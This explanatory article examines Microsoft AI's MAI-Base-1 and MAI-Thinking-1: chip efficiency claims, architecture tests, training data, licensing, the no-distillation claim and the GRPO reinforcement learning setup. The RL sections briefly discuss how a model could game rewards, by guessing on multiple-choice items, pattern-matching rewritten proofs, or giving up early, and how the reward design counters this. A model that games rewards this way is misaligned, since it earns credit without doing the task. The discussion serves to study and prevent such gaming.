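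Microsoft has cited the result widely. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), from the June conference, describes it as a "1.4x performance-per-watt gain" on top of an earlier 30 percent improvement. In January, Microsoft credited Maia 200 with 30 percent better performance per dollar than the newest hardware in its fleet. If that is the earlier improvement, the two gains can't be multiplied, because one is per dollar and the other per watt. On its July earnings call, Microsoft again reported 40 percent better performance per watt for MAI models.

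The chip will matter more from 2027, when Microsoft plans to make the Maia family the main system for running its own products, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). Practitioners have questioned Microsoft's tokens-per-watt claim for the next chip, Maia 300.

### How Microsoft AI tested its design choices

Microsoft AI tested designs on its scaling ladders of small models because training several trillion-parameter models for comparison would cost far too much. In each ladder, the number of layers determines every other dimension. The width, for instance, is 256/3 times the number of layers, or 6,656 for 78 layers. The smallest model has 12 layers and 365 million active parameters. Every model in a test gets the same number of training tokens per active parameter, usually 100 to 200 in architecture tests.

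The final model was trained on far more, about 865 tokens per active parameter in the main run alone. With the same computing budget, Microsoft AI could have trained a larger model on less text and probably reached a lower error. It chose a smaller model with longer training because the extra training happens only once, while a larger model needs more computation for every request.

For each existing design, Microsoft AI fits a curve to the ladder's results:

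L = AC^(−α) + E

L is the prediction error and C is the amount of compute used in training. E is the error that no amount of training would remove, A sets the size of the error that training can remove, and α sets how quickly that removable error shrinks as C grows. Half of the weight in L goes to coding, 35 percent to science and mathematics, and the rest to general knowledge and other languages.

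Suppose a new design reaches error L′ at cost C′. Writing f for the fitted curve, f⁻¹(L′) is what the existing design would have to spend to reach the same error, and

efficiency gain = f⁻¹(L′) / C′

On an invented curve with A = 1, α = 0.1 and E = 0.5, the existing design has an error of 1.5 with 1 unit of compute. A new design using the same compute has an error of 1.474, which is less than 2 percent lower. The existing design would need 1.30 units, or 30 percent more compute, to match that, so the efficiency gain is 1.30.

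A model design can save arithmetic operations but take more hours, as Microsoft AI found when it tested experts in every layer. The better of the two variants, which added a shared expert that processes all tokens, had an efficiency gain of 1.03 in operations but 0.82 in hours, where anything below 1 is a loss. One likely reason for the loss in hours is that putting experts in every layer doubles the number of exchanges between chips.

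Keeping experts in every second layer was therefore sensible for Microsoft AI, but the test doesn't settle which layout is better in general. The training hours it measured depend on the company's own training software, and a team with better software for the variant might get the opposite result. The largest model tested had 2.6 billion active parameters, a thirteenth of the final model's number. The test also didn't measure the model's running time, which is what customers pay for.

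In another test, Microsoft AI varied the number of experts while still using eight per token. Compared with 256 experts, 512 improved efficiency by a factor of about 1.19 and 1,024 by about 1.35, with almost no extra arithmetic per token. But going from 512 to 1,024 in the final model would have raised the total to about 1.9 trillion parameters and nearly doubled the memory, for a further efficiency gain of about 14 percent. Microsoft AI chose 512 to balance quality against the cost of training and running the model.

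### The training run

Microsoft AI trained the base model in three phases. In the main phase, 8,192 GB200 chips processed 30 trillion tokens, mostly code, web text and scientific material, in sequences of 16,384 tokens. The same number of chips then processed 3.4 trillion tokens in sequences of 65,536. In the last phase, 4,096 chips processed 150 billion tokens in sequences of 262,144, the length of the model's context window. Long sequences take a lot of compute because of the comparisons in the global layers, and the model needed full-length sequences for less than half a percent of its training tokens.

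The main run lost 51 hours to failures, restarts and slowdowns. Microsoft AI says 90 percent of the run's time was productive, which implies a run of about 510 hours, or three weeks. Of the lost time, 18 hours went to chips running more slowly than they should, 14 to periods without training, and 6.5 to repeating work after a failure. The prediction error jumped several times early on, mostly on code, when the router sent too many tokens to a few experts. The error came back down each time without intervention.

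While the chips were working, they reached only about 20 percent of their theoretical speed. Even that figure is generous, because Microsoft AI measured against the chips' speed in 16-bit arithmetic but ran much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. Microsoft AI deliberately gave up some speed by turning off some faster communication features, so that two runs with the same settings on the same hardware would produce models identical down to the last bit, which makes errors easier to trace.

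The design also lowered chip utilization, which fell from 22 percent to 16 when Microsoft AI moved from 192 experts to 512 and introduced the compression. The experts' calculations became smaller, and the chips spent more time waiting for instructions. The engineers brought utilization back up to 20 percent. The new version still had an efficiency gain of 1.69 over the version two generations earlier.

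### How the base model compares

Microsoft AI compared MAI-Base-1 with four open-weight base models and one of its own earlier models by measuring bits per byte on text it had kept out of training. A model needs one bit to encode the correct next token if it gives that token a probability of one half, and two bits if it gives it one quarter. The score is the total number of bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, which makes it comparable between models with different tokenizers, and a lower score is better. At MAI-Base-1's score on code, a file of one million bytes would shrink to about 30,500 bytes.

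| Base model | Active / total parameters | Code | Questions and answers | Science and technology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49B / 1.6T | 0.2401 | 0.4344 | 0.3939 | 0.3788 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 35B / 1T | 0.2441 | 0.4421 | 0.3978 | 0.3844 |
| Kimi K2 | 32B / 1T | 0.2478 | 0.4459 | 0.4038 | 0.3853 |
| Microsoft AI's earlier model | 23B / 612B | 0.2483 | 0.4511 | 0.4133 | 0.3937 |
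| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37B / 685B | 0.2505 | 0.4549 | 0.4149 | 0.4075 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B / 31B | 0.2594 | 0.4627 | 0.4386 | 0.4280 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is best on all four tests, by 1 to 1.7 percent. It has 1.4 times as many active parameters as MAI-Base-1 and 1.6 times as many in total, so it needs more arithmetic and more memory. MAI-Base-1 beats every model with a similar number of active parameters, but its lead over Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is small, and is only 0.2 percent in mathematics.

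Google's Gemma 4 31B is an example of the "mid-size dense model" that Microsoft's product page mentions. It does nearly as much arithmetic per token as MAI-Base-1 and needs about a thirtieth of the memory for its parameters, but its scores are 4 to 11 percent worse. MAI-Base-1's extra parameters very probably explain some of that difference, but it is impossible to tell how much from the table because the two companies also trained on different data.

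All of these comparisons favored MAI-Base-1, because the tests come from the same collection that Microsoft AI spent months using to choose an architecture and a mix of training data that would score low on this kind of text. The code test is the source code of its own training software. As far as Microsoft AI can tell, none of the rivals had trained on these texts either, but their developers had not tuned their models to them. A narrow lead like the one over Kimi K2 could easily disappear on tests that someone else had chosen. DeepSeek V4 Pro's win is more convincing because it came despite MAI-Base-1's advantage.

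## The training data and the claim of no distillation

The architecture explains only part of MAI-Base-1's performance, and the rest depends on the training data. Microsoft AI breaks down the 30 trillion tokens of the main training run as follows. Unique tokens are those left in each category after it removed duplicates, and the last column shows how many times, on average, the model was trained on them.

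| Category | Unique tokens (trillions) | Tokens read (trillions) | Share of training | Average readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 54.6% | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering (STEM) | 2.2 | 4.7 | 15.8% | 2.17 |
| Web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.06 |

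Microsoft AI chose the data mixture using the same score it used to choose the architecture. Code counts for half of that score, which helps explain why it makes up more than half of the training mixture. Good mathematical text is scarce, so the training run went through it more than five times. Ordinary web text and PDFs are plentiful, and the run used only about half of what was available. Microsoft AI did not let any dataset repeat more than eight times.

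The web contributed more than the 14.9 percent listed for it. Microsoft AI extracted about 1.4 trillion tokens of science and mathematics from web pages, and the table counts these under their subjects. It also counts a French chemistry text as science, so the model was trained on more foreign-language text than the last row shows.

Most of the code came from public repositories on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share software. Finished files supplied 1.26 trillion tokens. Commits, which are saved changes to a project, supplied 4.5 trillion, and pull requests, which are proposed changes with the discussion about them, supplied 1.19 trillion. Most of the available code therefore shows programmers modifying software, which is also what a coding agent does. For each commit, the model received the files from before the change and was trained only to predict the change.

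The follow-up phases drew on the same collection, with 55 percent code, 35 percent science and mathematics, and 10 percent everything else.

### From web page to training text

Microsoft AI prepared all of this text itself from web pages, web PDFs, books and journals, and GitHub code. Most of the web pages came from its own crawler, a program that follows links and downloads what it finds. Very few of those pages ended up in the general web text:

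| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Downloaded and converted to text | 1.2 trillion |
| After filters for adult, pirated and prohibited content | 794 billion |
| After removal of exact duplicates | 423 billion |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 190 billion, of which 73 billion in English |
| General English pages after quality filters | 4.6 billion |

Microsoft AI put Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, through the same process. The process reduced about 300 billion pages to 24.2 billion, and 2.8 billion English pages passed the quality filters.

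Converting a web page to text means separating the article from the menus and formatting around it. The open-source program Trafilatura does this well for ordinary pages but often loses equations and code. For science pages, Microsoft AI wrote its own extractor, which splits the page into sections and has a language model mark each one to keep or remove. The language model can't add or rewrite text. Microsoft AI kept the raw markup in Wikipedia articles, which takes about three times as many tokens but gave better results. It also collected about 10 billion PDFs, kept 620 million, and ran those through Azure's text-recognition service.

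Exact duplicates are easy to find, but near-duplicates, such as a press release that 40 newspapers printed with different headlines, take more work. The standard approach is to break each page into short overlapping sequences and calculate

similarity = sequences found in both pages / sequences found in at least one

Microsoft AI's threshold for removing near-duplicate pages is a similarity of 0.8. If two pages have 500 sequences each and share 450, their similarity is 450/550, or 0.82, and Microsoft AI removes one of them. If they share 440, their similarity is 0.79 and both stay. Comparing 423 billion pages directly would mean checking about 9 × 10²² pairs, so the software compares short fingerprints of the pages and only looks at likely matches. A further step catches texts that mean the same thing in different words. These are common in code, where thousands of students have written the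 same homework program. Microsoft AI keeps only a few texts from each group.

To remove AI-written text, Microsoft AI scored web pages with its own detector, inspected sites by hand, and dropped whole sites that contained a lot of it. An occasional AI-written article on an otherwise human-written site could easily get through. Microsoft AI claims only to have made "an effort" to remove this text, and doesn't report the detector's error rate.

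The gap is probably larger in the code. Microsoft AI lists filters for files that build tools generate, but none for code written by language models. The GitHub data run to June 2025, about four years after programmers began using AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot. Code is the largest category in the table, and it almost certainly includes some written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, though nobody included it to teach MAI-Base-1 to imitate them.

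Leaked test questions are a similar problem, because people post benchmarks and their solutions online. In one Microsoft AI experiment, data meant to improve coding also raised scores on quizzes about obscure general knowledge, apparently because GitHub holds copies of them. Microsoft AI excluded Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such datasets, and removed text that closely matched known test questions, though it calls these methods imperfect. It also removed every pull request used in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software engineering. It doesn't mention doing this for SWE-Bench Pro, the test it used for its comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, although it did screen the code against unspecified "coding problems" from its evaluations.

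### When the better mixture became the worse one

As with the architecture, Microsoft AI compared candidate data mixtures on small models, this time several thousand of them. This works only if the best mixture for small models is also the best for large ones, and an experiment with an earlier generation of the model showed that it may not be.

The team prepared two mixtures from the same sources. One was about half code, and the other had much more science and mathematics. In small models, the STEM-heavy mixture gave a lower error on held-out science text. The team then trained two models with 23 billion active parameters, one on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens, and changed nothing else. The STEM-heavy model led early on, but about halfway through, the code-heavy model overtook it on the same science text and stayed ahead.

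Microsoft AI traced the reversal to two sources of good science text that contained more near-duplicates and less variety than the rest. The sources made up 11.8 percent of the STEM-heavy mixture and 0.3 percent of the other, or roughly 2.4 trillion tokens versus 60 billion over the full run. The company hypothesizes that they help a small model, which is still learning the basics, but add little to a large one that has already learned them.

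This is plausible but unproven. The two mixtures differed in many other weights, and Microsoft AI doesn't report a third run that kept the STEM-heavy mixture and removed only the two suspect sources. Another possible explanation is that training on code itself helps with science, but Microsoft AI's other results count somewhat against it. When the team varied the mixture and measured the error on graduate-level physics, adding more code did not seem to help.

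The team now checks how each mixture's advantage changes with scale. For MAI-Base-1, it retrained the best few candidates with 2.8 times as much compute, and the same mixture performed best. That is reassuring, but the final run was far larger, and the earlier reversal appeared only in a large run.

In the follow-up phases, Microsoft AI also limited sources that the model seemed to have memorized. The team measured how much of the recent improvement on each source came from tokens that the model already predicted with more than 99 percent confidence. If the share was high, the model had probably memorized the source, so the team allowed fewer repetitions of it.

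### Conflicting cut-off dates

The model card gives July 2025 as the training cut-off, but the technical report gives a different date for each source: June 2025 for GitHub code, September 2025 for web pages, December 2025 for web PDFs, and March 2026 for books and journals. Some of the data are therefore from after July 2025. That date may be meant as the point up to which the model's knowledge is reasonably complete, but Microsoft AI doesn't explain it. Developers can expect patchy knowledge of later events, so they can't assume that a test question is new to the model just because it concerns something after July 2025.

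Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), published on the day the public preview opened, says that Microsoft collected some of the training data as late as July 2026, a month after it announced the model. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft kept training the model over the summer. That would fit the catalog's description of shorter reasoning and broader training in tool use, but not the catalog's version label of 1 June.

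### What "appropriately licensed" can mean

Microsoft has described the training data in several ways. On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted its promise of "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data" and wondered whether somebody had finally built a useful coding model without an unlicensed copy of the web. After reading the technical report, he corrected himself and said the data had the same licensing problems as every other major language model's. By 8 June, Microsoft AI was calling the data "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade" in its announcement, with no mention of licenses. But it still describes the data as "appropriately licensed" in the August catalog entry.

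In the technical report, Microsoft AI uses the more accurate phrase "publicly available and licensed". It doesn't give the share of each, but the table gives a good idea. Books and journals, the main category it describes as coming through providers and publishers, make up 3.1 percent of training. Other purchased datasets may add to this. Even so, *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* says that Microsoft trained the base model "primarily on licensed material", which is very hard to reconcile with a mixture dominated by GitHub and the web, unless that phrase includes material under open-source licenses.

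Code licenses are a serious complication. Much public code has one, and while some licenses allow almost any use, others set conditions. When code has no license, the author normally keeps all rights, even if anyone can read it. Microsoft AI describes its GitHub filters in detail but doesn't mention checking licenses. The press focused on Common Crawl, but the question of code licenses concerns a much larger part of the training.

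Microsoft relies on opt-outs for web pages. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what automated visitors may not fetch, and similar tags on individual pages. According to the data summary, Microsoft also excludes pages behind paywalls or passwords and sites on the US government's list of notorious piracy markets. WinBuzzer's *Training Details For Microsoft New In-House AI Models* (2026) argues that an opt-out is not a license, because it leaves each publisher to refuse rather than recording permission before use. The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* compares relying on opt-outs to treating an unlocked door as consent to a break-in, and suggests that Microsoft is relying on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Microsoft can't get permission through Common Crawl either, since Common Crawl's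 terms grant no rights to the pages it stores.

The critics are right about the word "licensed", but copying without a license isn't necessarily illegal. For text and data mining, EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, so respecting robots.txt carries legal weight in Europe. In the United States, the outcome depends on how courts apply fair use. "Appropriately licensed" may mean only that Microsoft got licenses where its lawyers thought it needed them. That is a defensible policy, but a weaker promise than most buyers would infer.

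A stricter standard for training data is possible. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. At a typical four bytes per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens, a fifteenth of the unique text available for MAI-Base-1. A company that insisted on this standard would have to train on far less text, repeat it many times, or buy much more.

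### What the public can trace

EU law requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The June model card has a heading for this summary, with a note that the provider had not supplied it. Microsoft published the summary on 12 August, the date it gives for placing the model on the EU market. The summary contains new information.

It identifies the crawler as Bingbot, which also collects pages for Microsoft's search engine. A newspaper that blocks Bingbot completely would keep its articles out of future training data but might also disappear from Bing. To opt out of training and stay in Bing, it has to use the page-level tags. Microsoft checked robots.txt when it accessed the pages for training, so a publisher that opts out now is too late for this model.

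The summary is vague on other points. Under the heading for the most relevant domain names, Microsoft describes the top 10 percent only by type, such as news outlets, document-sharing services and scientific publishers. It keeps its data deals confidential. Asked whether it used personal data, it answers that it "follows applicable laws and best practices". The summary also mentions images for vision tasks, although the model handles only text, so Microsoft probably reused some wording from another model's summary.

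In the technical report, Microsoft AI gives privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons for withholding the full list of datasets and providers. Microsoft's own staff may well be able to look up where a document came from, but a customer can't, and neither can an author who wants to know whether the model was trained on her book.

The catalog doesn't list the model's languages, but the summary gives some information about them. Microsoft says the training data are mainly English, with real coverage of a dozen other languages, including German, Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, and limited coverage of several more, such as Turkish and Ukrainian. Microsoft does not name Polish in either group. A language's presence in the training data does not mean that Microsoft has tested the model in it.

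### What "no distillation" rules out

Microsoft's claim is that it did not distill from other companies' models. Bouchard, who makes explainers about AI research, goes further and writes that Microsoft "refused to use synthetic data". That is true only of the base model's training. The later stages depend heavily on text from language models, and other models also helped at several points along the way:

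| Job | Model | How the output enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Finding texts with the same meaning, helping to score web pages | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Selection of text |
| Judging the quality of web pages about code | Qwen3-30B | Selection of text |
| Trimming science pages | Not named | Selection of text |
| Solving practice problems to rate their difficulty | Not named | Selection of problems |
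| Writing and rewriting practice tasks | Not named in the technical report | Tasks for the model to attempt |
| Scoring the model's attempts | Microsoft's own for some tasks, otherwise not named | Scores |
| Writing answers and reasoning to imitate | Microsoft's own | Text to reproduce |
| Grading some of the published tests | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None |

Only the second-to-last row is distillation in the usual sense. For that row, Microsoft says in its data summary that the outputs it trained on came from internal versions of its own model, including the specialists it merged into MAI-Thinking-1. If that is accurate, the claim of no distillation holds.

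The claim leaves room for other companies' models to influence training. Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, helped select MAI-Base-1's training data. Microsoft says it did not use publicly available models to create outputs "for direct training". That wording could still allow another company's model to write a practice task, since the model trains on its own attempts at the task, not on the task's text. It could also allow another company's model to act as a judge in training. A judge's pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, far less than a 5,000-token solution from a teacher model, which shows the student model what to write at every step.

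In its announcement, Microsoft AI argues that a company can't fully understand a model without accounting for "what shaped" it. By that standard, it should identify the unnamed judges and task writers, even if none of them counts as a teacher.

### Conversations from Copilot

Microsoft also used conversations from the consumer version of Copilot, its chat assistant. It filtered out identifying details and left out users who had opted out, along with certain other groups listed in its privacy policy. Everyone else's conversations could be included by default. Microsoft AI was stricter with the base model, using data from Microsoft products only if users had opted in or an agreement covered the use. Microsoft says it did not train on people's conversations with MAI-Thinking-1.

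The Copilot logs matter for the distillation claim because Copilot has long run on OpenAI's models. If Microsoft had trained MAI-Thinking-1 to reproduce Copilot's answers, it would have been distilling OpenAI's work. According to the data summary, the logs supplied prompts and context, and Microsoft's own models wrote all the answers that MAI-Thinking-1 learned to imitate. Microsoft also used the logs to help train the reward models, which score answers.

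Some of OpenAI's text may still have reached the model as context. Later questions in a long conversation usually make sense only alongside the assistant's earlier answers. Microsoft AI also used conversations from Arena, presumably the website where people compare answers from rival models, and it doesn't say whether it removed those models' replies. Replies used as context influence a model much less than replies it is trained to reproduce, but using them would mean the separation isn't quite as clean as the marketing suggests.

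### Is a borrowed start really a handicap?

Avoiding other companies' models is a change for Microsoft. Its earlier Phi models learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, and MAI-DS-R1 was adapted from DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft AI now argues against distillation, claiming among other things that an imitator "struggles to adapt to new situations".

In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who specializes in the later stages of training, says developers mainly use a stronger model's answers to get a new model started, typically with about a million prompts. A long process of filtering and reinforcement learning follows, and it accounts for a growing share of the final performance. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher. If he is right, most "distilled" reasoning models also learn much of what they can do, and Microsoft's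 contrast between learned and inherited ability is too sharp.

Microsoft AI has some evidence to support its argument that too much imitation does harm. When it trained new versions of its model on the reasoning of earlier ones, about a million examples were enough to pass on the earlier version's skill. It warns that many more could narrow the range of answers and leave reinforcement learning with little to explore. But this applies equally to imitating Microsoft's own models, and Lambert says other developers use about the same number of examples. In his survey of training recipes, he describes Microsoft's as "trace-distillation" and places it close to DeepSeek R1's.

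The remaining difference is which model was the teacher, and that has commercial value whether or not it improves the model. Lambert says that developers who want the reasoning from another company's model often have to get around the intended behavior of its service, because the reasoning is hidden. Customers of MAI-Thinking-1 are less likely to be caught up in a dispute over that. Lambert explains in *Lecture 7* that developers turned to synthetic data because it was cheaper and faster than paying people, but that it only worked once they had models about as good as GPT-4. Microsoft AI's decision not to use another company's model took more time, because it first had to train its own model until it was good enough to be the teacher.

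Outsiders can't verify the claim without the training data, but they can look for signs of distillation. Lambert notes that models trained on Claude's answers sometimes say they are Claude. If MAI-Thinking-1 did this, it would be a reason to ask Microsoft about it, although a model could also learn this from chatbot transcripts on the web. Giving its own name would prove very little, because a small amount of later training can teach a model its name.

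## How reinforcement learning taught the model to reason

MAI-Base-1 had no teacher model's reasoning to copy, so it had to learn to reason from its own attempts. Training on trillions of tokens of science and mathematics had already enabled it to solve some problems some of the time. Reinforcement learning depends on those occasional successes, because it can only make an attempt more likely if the model first produces it.

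The training ran for thousands of steps, and the main technical difficulty was keeping it stable for that long. Microsoft AI describes the improvement as log-linear, meaning each doubling of the number of steps adds about the same gain. If going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 adds 5 points to a test score, the next 5 points take another 2,000 steps and the 5 after that take 4,000. Because later gains take so many steps, a method that becomes unstable after a few hundred is of little use.

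### Scoring attempts against each other

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), with its DeepSeekMath model. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well the model will do, then compares the actual score with the prediction. GRPO drops the second network to save on training costs, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains. Instead, the model attempts the same problem many times, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often use far more attempts per problem with GRPO than with other methods. Microsoft AI uses 128 attempts per problem.

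Each attempt, or rollout, gets an "advantage":

A = (R − mean) / std

R is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation (std) are those of the group's scores. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 32 of the 128 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433, which gives

correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

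Training adjusts the probability of each attempt's tokens in proportion to these numbers. A correct attempt counts three times as much as a wrong one here because there are a third as many correct attempts.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training rewards a pointless detour in a correct attempt and discourages nine good steps in an attempt that goes wrong on the tenth. It reinforces good habits only on average, across many attempts. Suppose 32 of the 128 attempts check their work and 20 of those are correct, while only 12 of the other 96 are. The average advantage is then +0.87 for attempts that check and −0.29 for attempts that don't. Training therefore makes checking more common, even though the model was never told to check or rewarded specifically for checking.

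Microsoft AI also gives every token in a training batch equal weight. *AgentMath* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that first averages over the tokens within each attempt, so a token in a 10,000-token attempt has a tenth of the weight of one in a 1,000-token attempt. This means each token in a long, rambling failure is penalized only lightly, whereas with equal weights a failure counts in proportion to its length.

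### Keeping the model exploring

The model keeps changing while it trains on attempts that a slightly older version wrote. For each token, the training software therefore calculates

r = probability under the current model / probability under the version that wrote the attempt

If a token had a probability of 4 percent then and has 6 percent now, r is 1.5. GRPO sets limits on r. Once training pushes a token's r past a limit, that token stops contributing to the update, which keeps a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much.

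Microsoft AI sets these limits with a parameter ε of 0.6 and an adjustable allowance k that starts at 0:

lower limit = 1 − ε = 0.4

upper limit = 1 / (1 − ε) + k = 2.5 + k

At first, then, training on an attempt can raise a 4 percent token to 10 percent but no further.

The upper limit mainly affects unlikely tokens. A token at 90 percent can't exceed a ratio of 1.11, so it never reaches the limit. But a word like "Wait", which might begin a useful recheck of an answer, could start at 1 percent and need to become many times more likely. The model settles into its most likely approach and stops trying others if the limit is too low, and its choices become increasingly random if the limit is too high. Other developers had already raised the upper limit without changing the lower one, a strategy called Clip-Higher, which *AgentMath* adopts to help its model learn unlikely tokens that matter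 in complex reasoning. Microsoft AI found that the limit needed careful tuning, so it automated the adjustment.

This adjustment, called adaptive entropy control, is the first of two changes to GRPO. Entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are, and is zero when it is always certain of the next token. The target is 0.3, roughly the entropy of a model that always chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 91 and 9 percent. After each training step, the software raises k by 0.25 if the entropy is below the target and lowers it by the same amount if it is above. Since k can range from 0 to 2.5, the upper limit moves between 2.5 and 5.0. At 5.0, the 4 percent token could rise to 20 percent. In Microsoft AI's tests, adaptive control worked better than the more direct approach of adding an entropy bonus to the training objective.

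Standard GRPO also penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed reference model. Microsoft AI's formula omits this penalty, as does the one in *AgentMath*. Omitting it makes sense when training is meant to move the model far from where it started.

### Keeping the training stable

The usual limits on r don't apply when the model has moved in the wrong direction, for example when a token from a failed attempt has become more likely. This exception was meant to let training correct such mistakes freely, but it also allows r to become very large. If the token had a probability of 0.1 percent when the model wrote the attempt and has 20 percent now, r is 200, and the token affects the update 200 times as strongly as it would if its probability hadn't changed. Microsoft AI found that cases like this sometimes caused huge, destructive updates. Its second change to GRPO is an outer clip, which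 in effect removes any token with r above 50 from the update.

Extreme ratios can arise because some attempts are out of date. Some chips write attempts while others train the model, and neither group waits for the other. The training chips send out new parameters after every five updates and discard any attempt by a version more than eight transfers, or 40 updates, behind. The longest attempts, usually at the hardest problems, are the most out of date by the time they are finished. When the team allowed longer attempts, it made each update 10 percent smaller to compensate.

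Another cause is that the software that writes the attempts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities. In a mixture of experts, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, so the training software reuses the experts chosen when the model wrote the attempt. When writing, the model chooses only among the most likely tokens, which together account for 97 percent of the probability. The training software has to reuse this shortlist too. When the team let training take the excluded tokens into account, the run could collapse within a few steps.

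Generating the model's attempts takes far more hardware than training on them. In the largest job, Microsoft AI used 4,096 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to generate attempts and 768 to train. Chips fail regularly at this scale, so Rocket, the company's own system for coordinating them, moves unfinished work to other machines to keep the run going. Microsoft has since used Rocket for MAI Base 2, a model with three trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently*.

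### The reward formula

All three specialist models use the same formula for an attempt's score:

R = task score + 0.5 × language score − 0.25 × length score

For science and mathematics, the task score is normally 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (Software engineering and safety have their own task scores.)

The language score starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for every non-English word in the chain of thought, down to a minimum of 0. Forty such words lower the overall reward by 0.1 points, and 200 lower it by the full 0.5. The score is meant to keep training stable. As Microsoft AI allowed longer attempts, the model began to mix foreign words into its reasoning, which coincided with larger gaps between the probabilities in the two pieces of software. Only the chain of thought is scored, so the model can still answer in other languages, though it may well reason in English about a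 question in German.

The length score, as described earlier, is the share of attempts that solve the problem times the attempt's length as a fraction of the maximum. GRPO compares attempts only with others at the same problem, so what matters is how much a long attempt loses relative to a short one. Take two correct attempts, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 7,000, when the maximum is 8,000:

| | Easy problem (80% solved) | Hard problem (20% solved) |
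|---|---|---|
| Extra penalty for the long attempt | 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.0375 |
| Same penalty after dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.4) | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Typical advantage of a correct attempt | +0.5 | +2.0 |

On the easy problem, the long attempt loses three quarters of what a correct attempt typically earns, compared with about 5 percent on the hard problem.

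The weights also ensure that a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. Microsoft AI doesn't train on problems that the model solves more than 80 percent of the time, so the length penalty can't exceed 0.2. A correct attempt scores at least 0.8, even if it uses every available token and is full of foreign words. Since a short wrong attempt in perfect English scores at most 0.5, the model can't gain by giving up early.

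### Problems of the right difficulty

If all 128 attempts succeed or all 128 fail, the model learns nothing from them, because no attempt is better than the average. If nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it produces large advantages, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. A single success in 128 attempts gets an advantage of +11.3, even though it might be a lucky guess. That is more than six times the advantage of a success in the example with 32 correct attempts.

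Microsoft AI trains only on problems that the model solves between 10 and 80 percent of the time, or in 13 to 102 of 128 attempts. When 13 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +3. The team measures success rates with the current model, so the selected problems get harder as the model improves.

To avoid wasting 128 attempts on an unsuitable problem, the team first runs 16 and continues only if 5 to 80 percent of them are correct, which means between 1 and 12. A rejected problem therefore uses an eighth as many attempts as a full group. The test also discards some good problems by accident. If the model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, there is a 19 percent chance that all 16 attempts fail. Microsoft AI has millions of problems available, so it can lose some.

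Microsoft AI raised the limit on output length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 by repeatedly doubling it. Each doubling also weakened the length penalty, which depends on an attempt's length relative to the limit. On a problem that the model solves 80 percent of the time, a 4,000-token attempt loses 0.1 points under the 8,000-token limit but only 0.0125 under the 64,000-token limit.

### Five million problems with checkable answers

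The training set for science and mathematics contains more than 5 million problems, including over 550,000 in the hardest portion. The problems come from textbooks, academic PDFs, online forums, competition archives and outside vendors. Mathematics makes up 58.5 percent, physics 13.2 percent and chemistry 10.9 percent, and most of the rest is engineering, computer science and biology. The same specialist model also trained on 160,000 competitive programming problems. For these, the software runs the model's code on test cases instead of comparing answers.

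To turn a textbook into training problems, Microsoft AI converts the pages to text with software and has a language model mark the questions and answers. The answers are often in an appendix, so Microsoft AI matches each question to its likely answer and has a language model confirm the match. It then drops questions that contain their own answer or have no answer that can be checked.

A third of the problems originally asked for proofs, and about a tenth were multiple-choice questions. Microsoft AI had a language model rewrite most of these as questions with a definite answer. For example, "Prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n²" might become "What do the first 50 odd numbers add up to?", with the answer 2,500. The language model rewrote each problem three times, and the team dropped any problem for which the results didn't agree.

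Multiple-choice questions are a poor fit for this kind of training because a model can be rewarded for guessing. A model that picks at random among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so the question would pass the difficulty filter as suitably hard. Proofs have no short answer to compare, and judging them takes an AI model stronger than the one in training. Proof problems can be rewritten to ask for a short answer, but a model can then find that answer by spotting a pattern in the first few cases, without proving anything. This training therefore probably gave the model little direct practice in writing rigorous proofs.

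To score an attempt, the software extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key. An algebra program, SymPy, can recognize that 1/√2 and √2/2 are the same number. Where that isn't enough, a language model judges whether the answers match.

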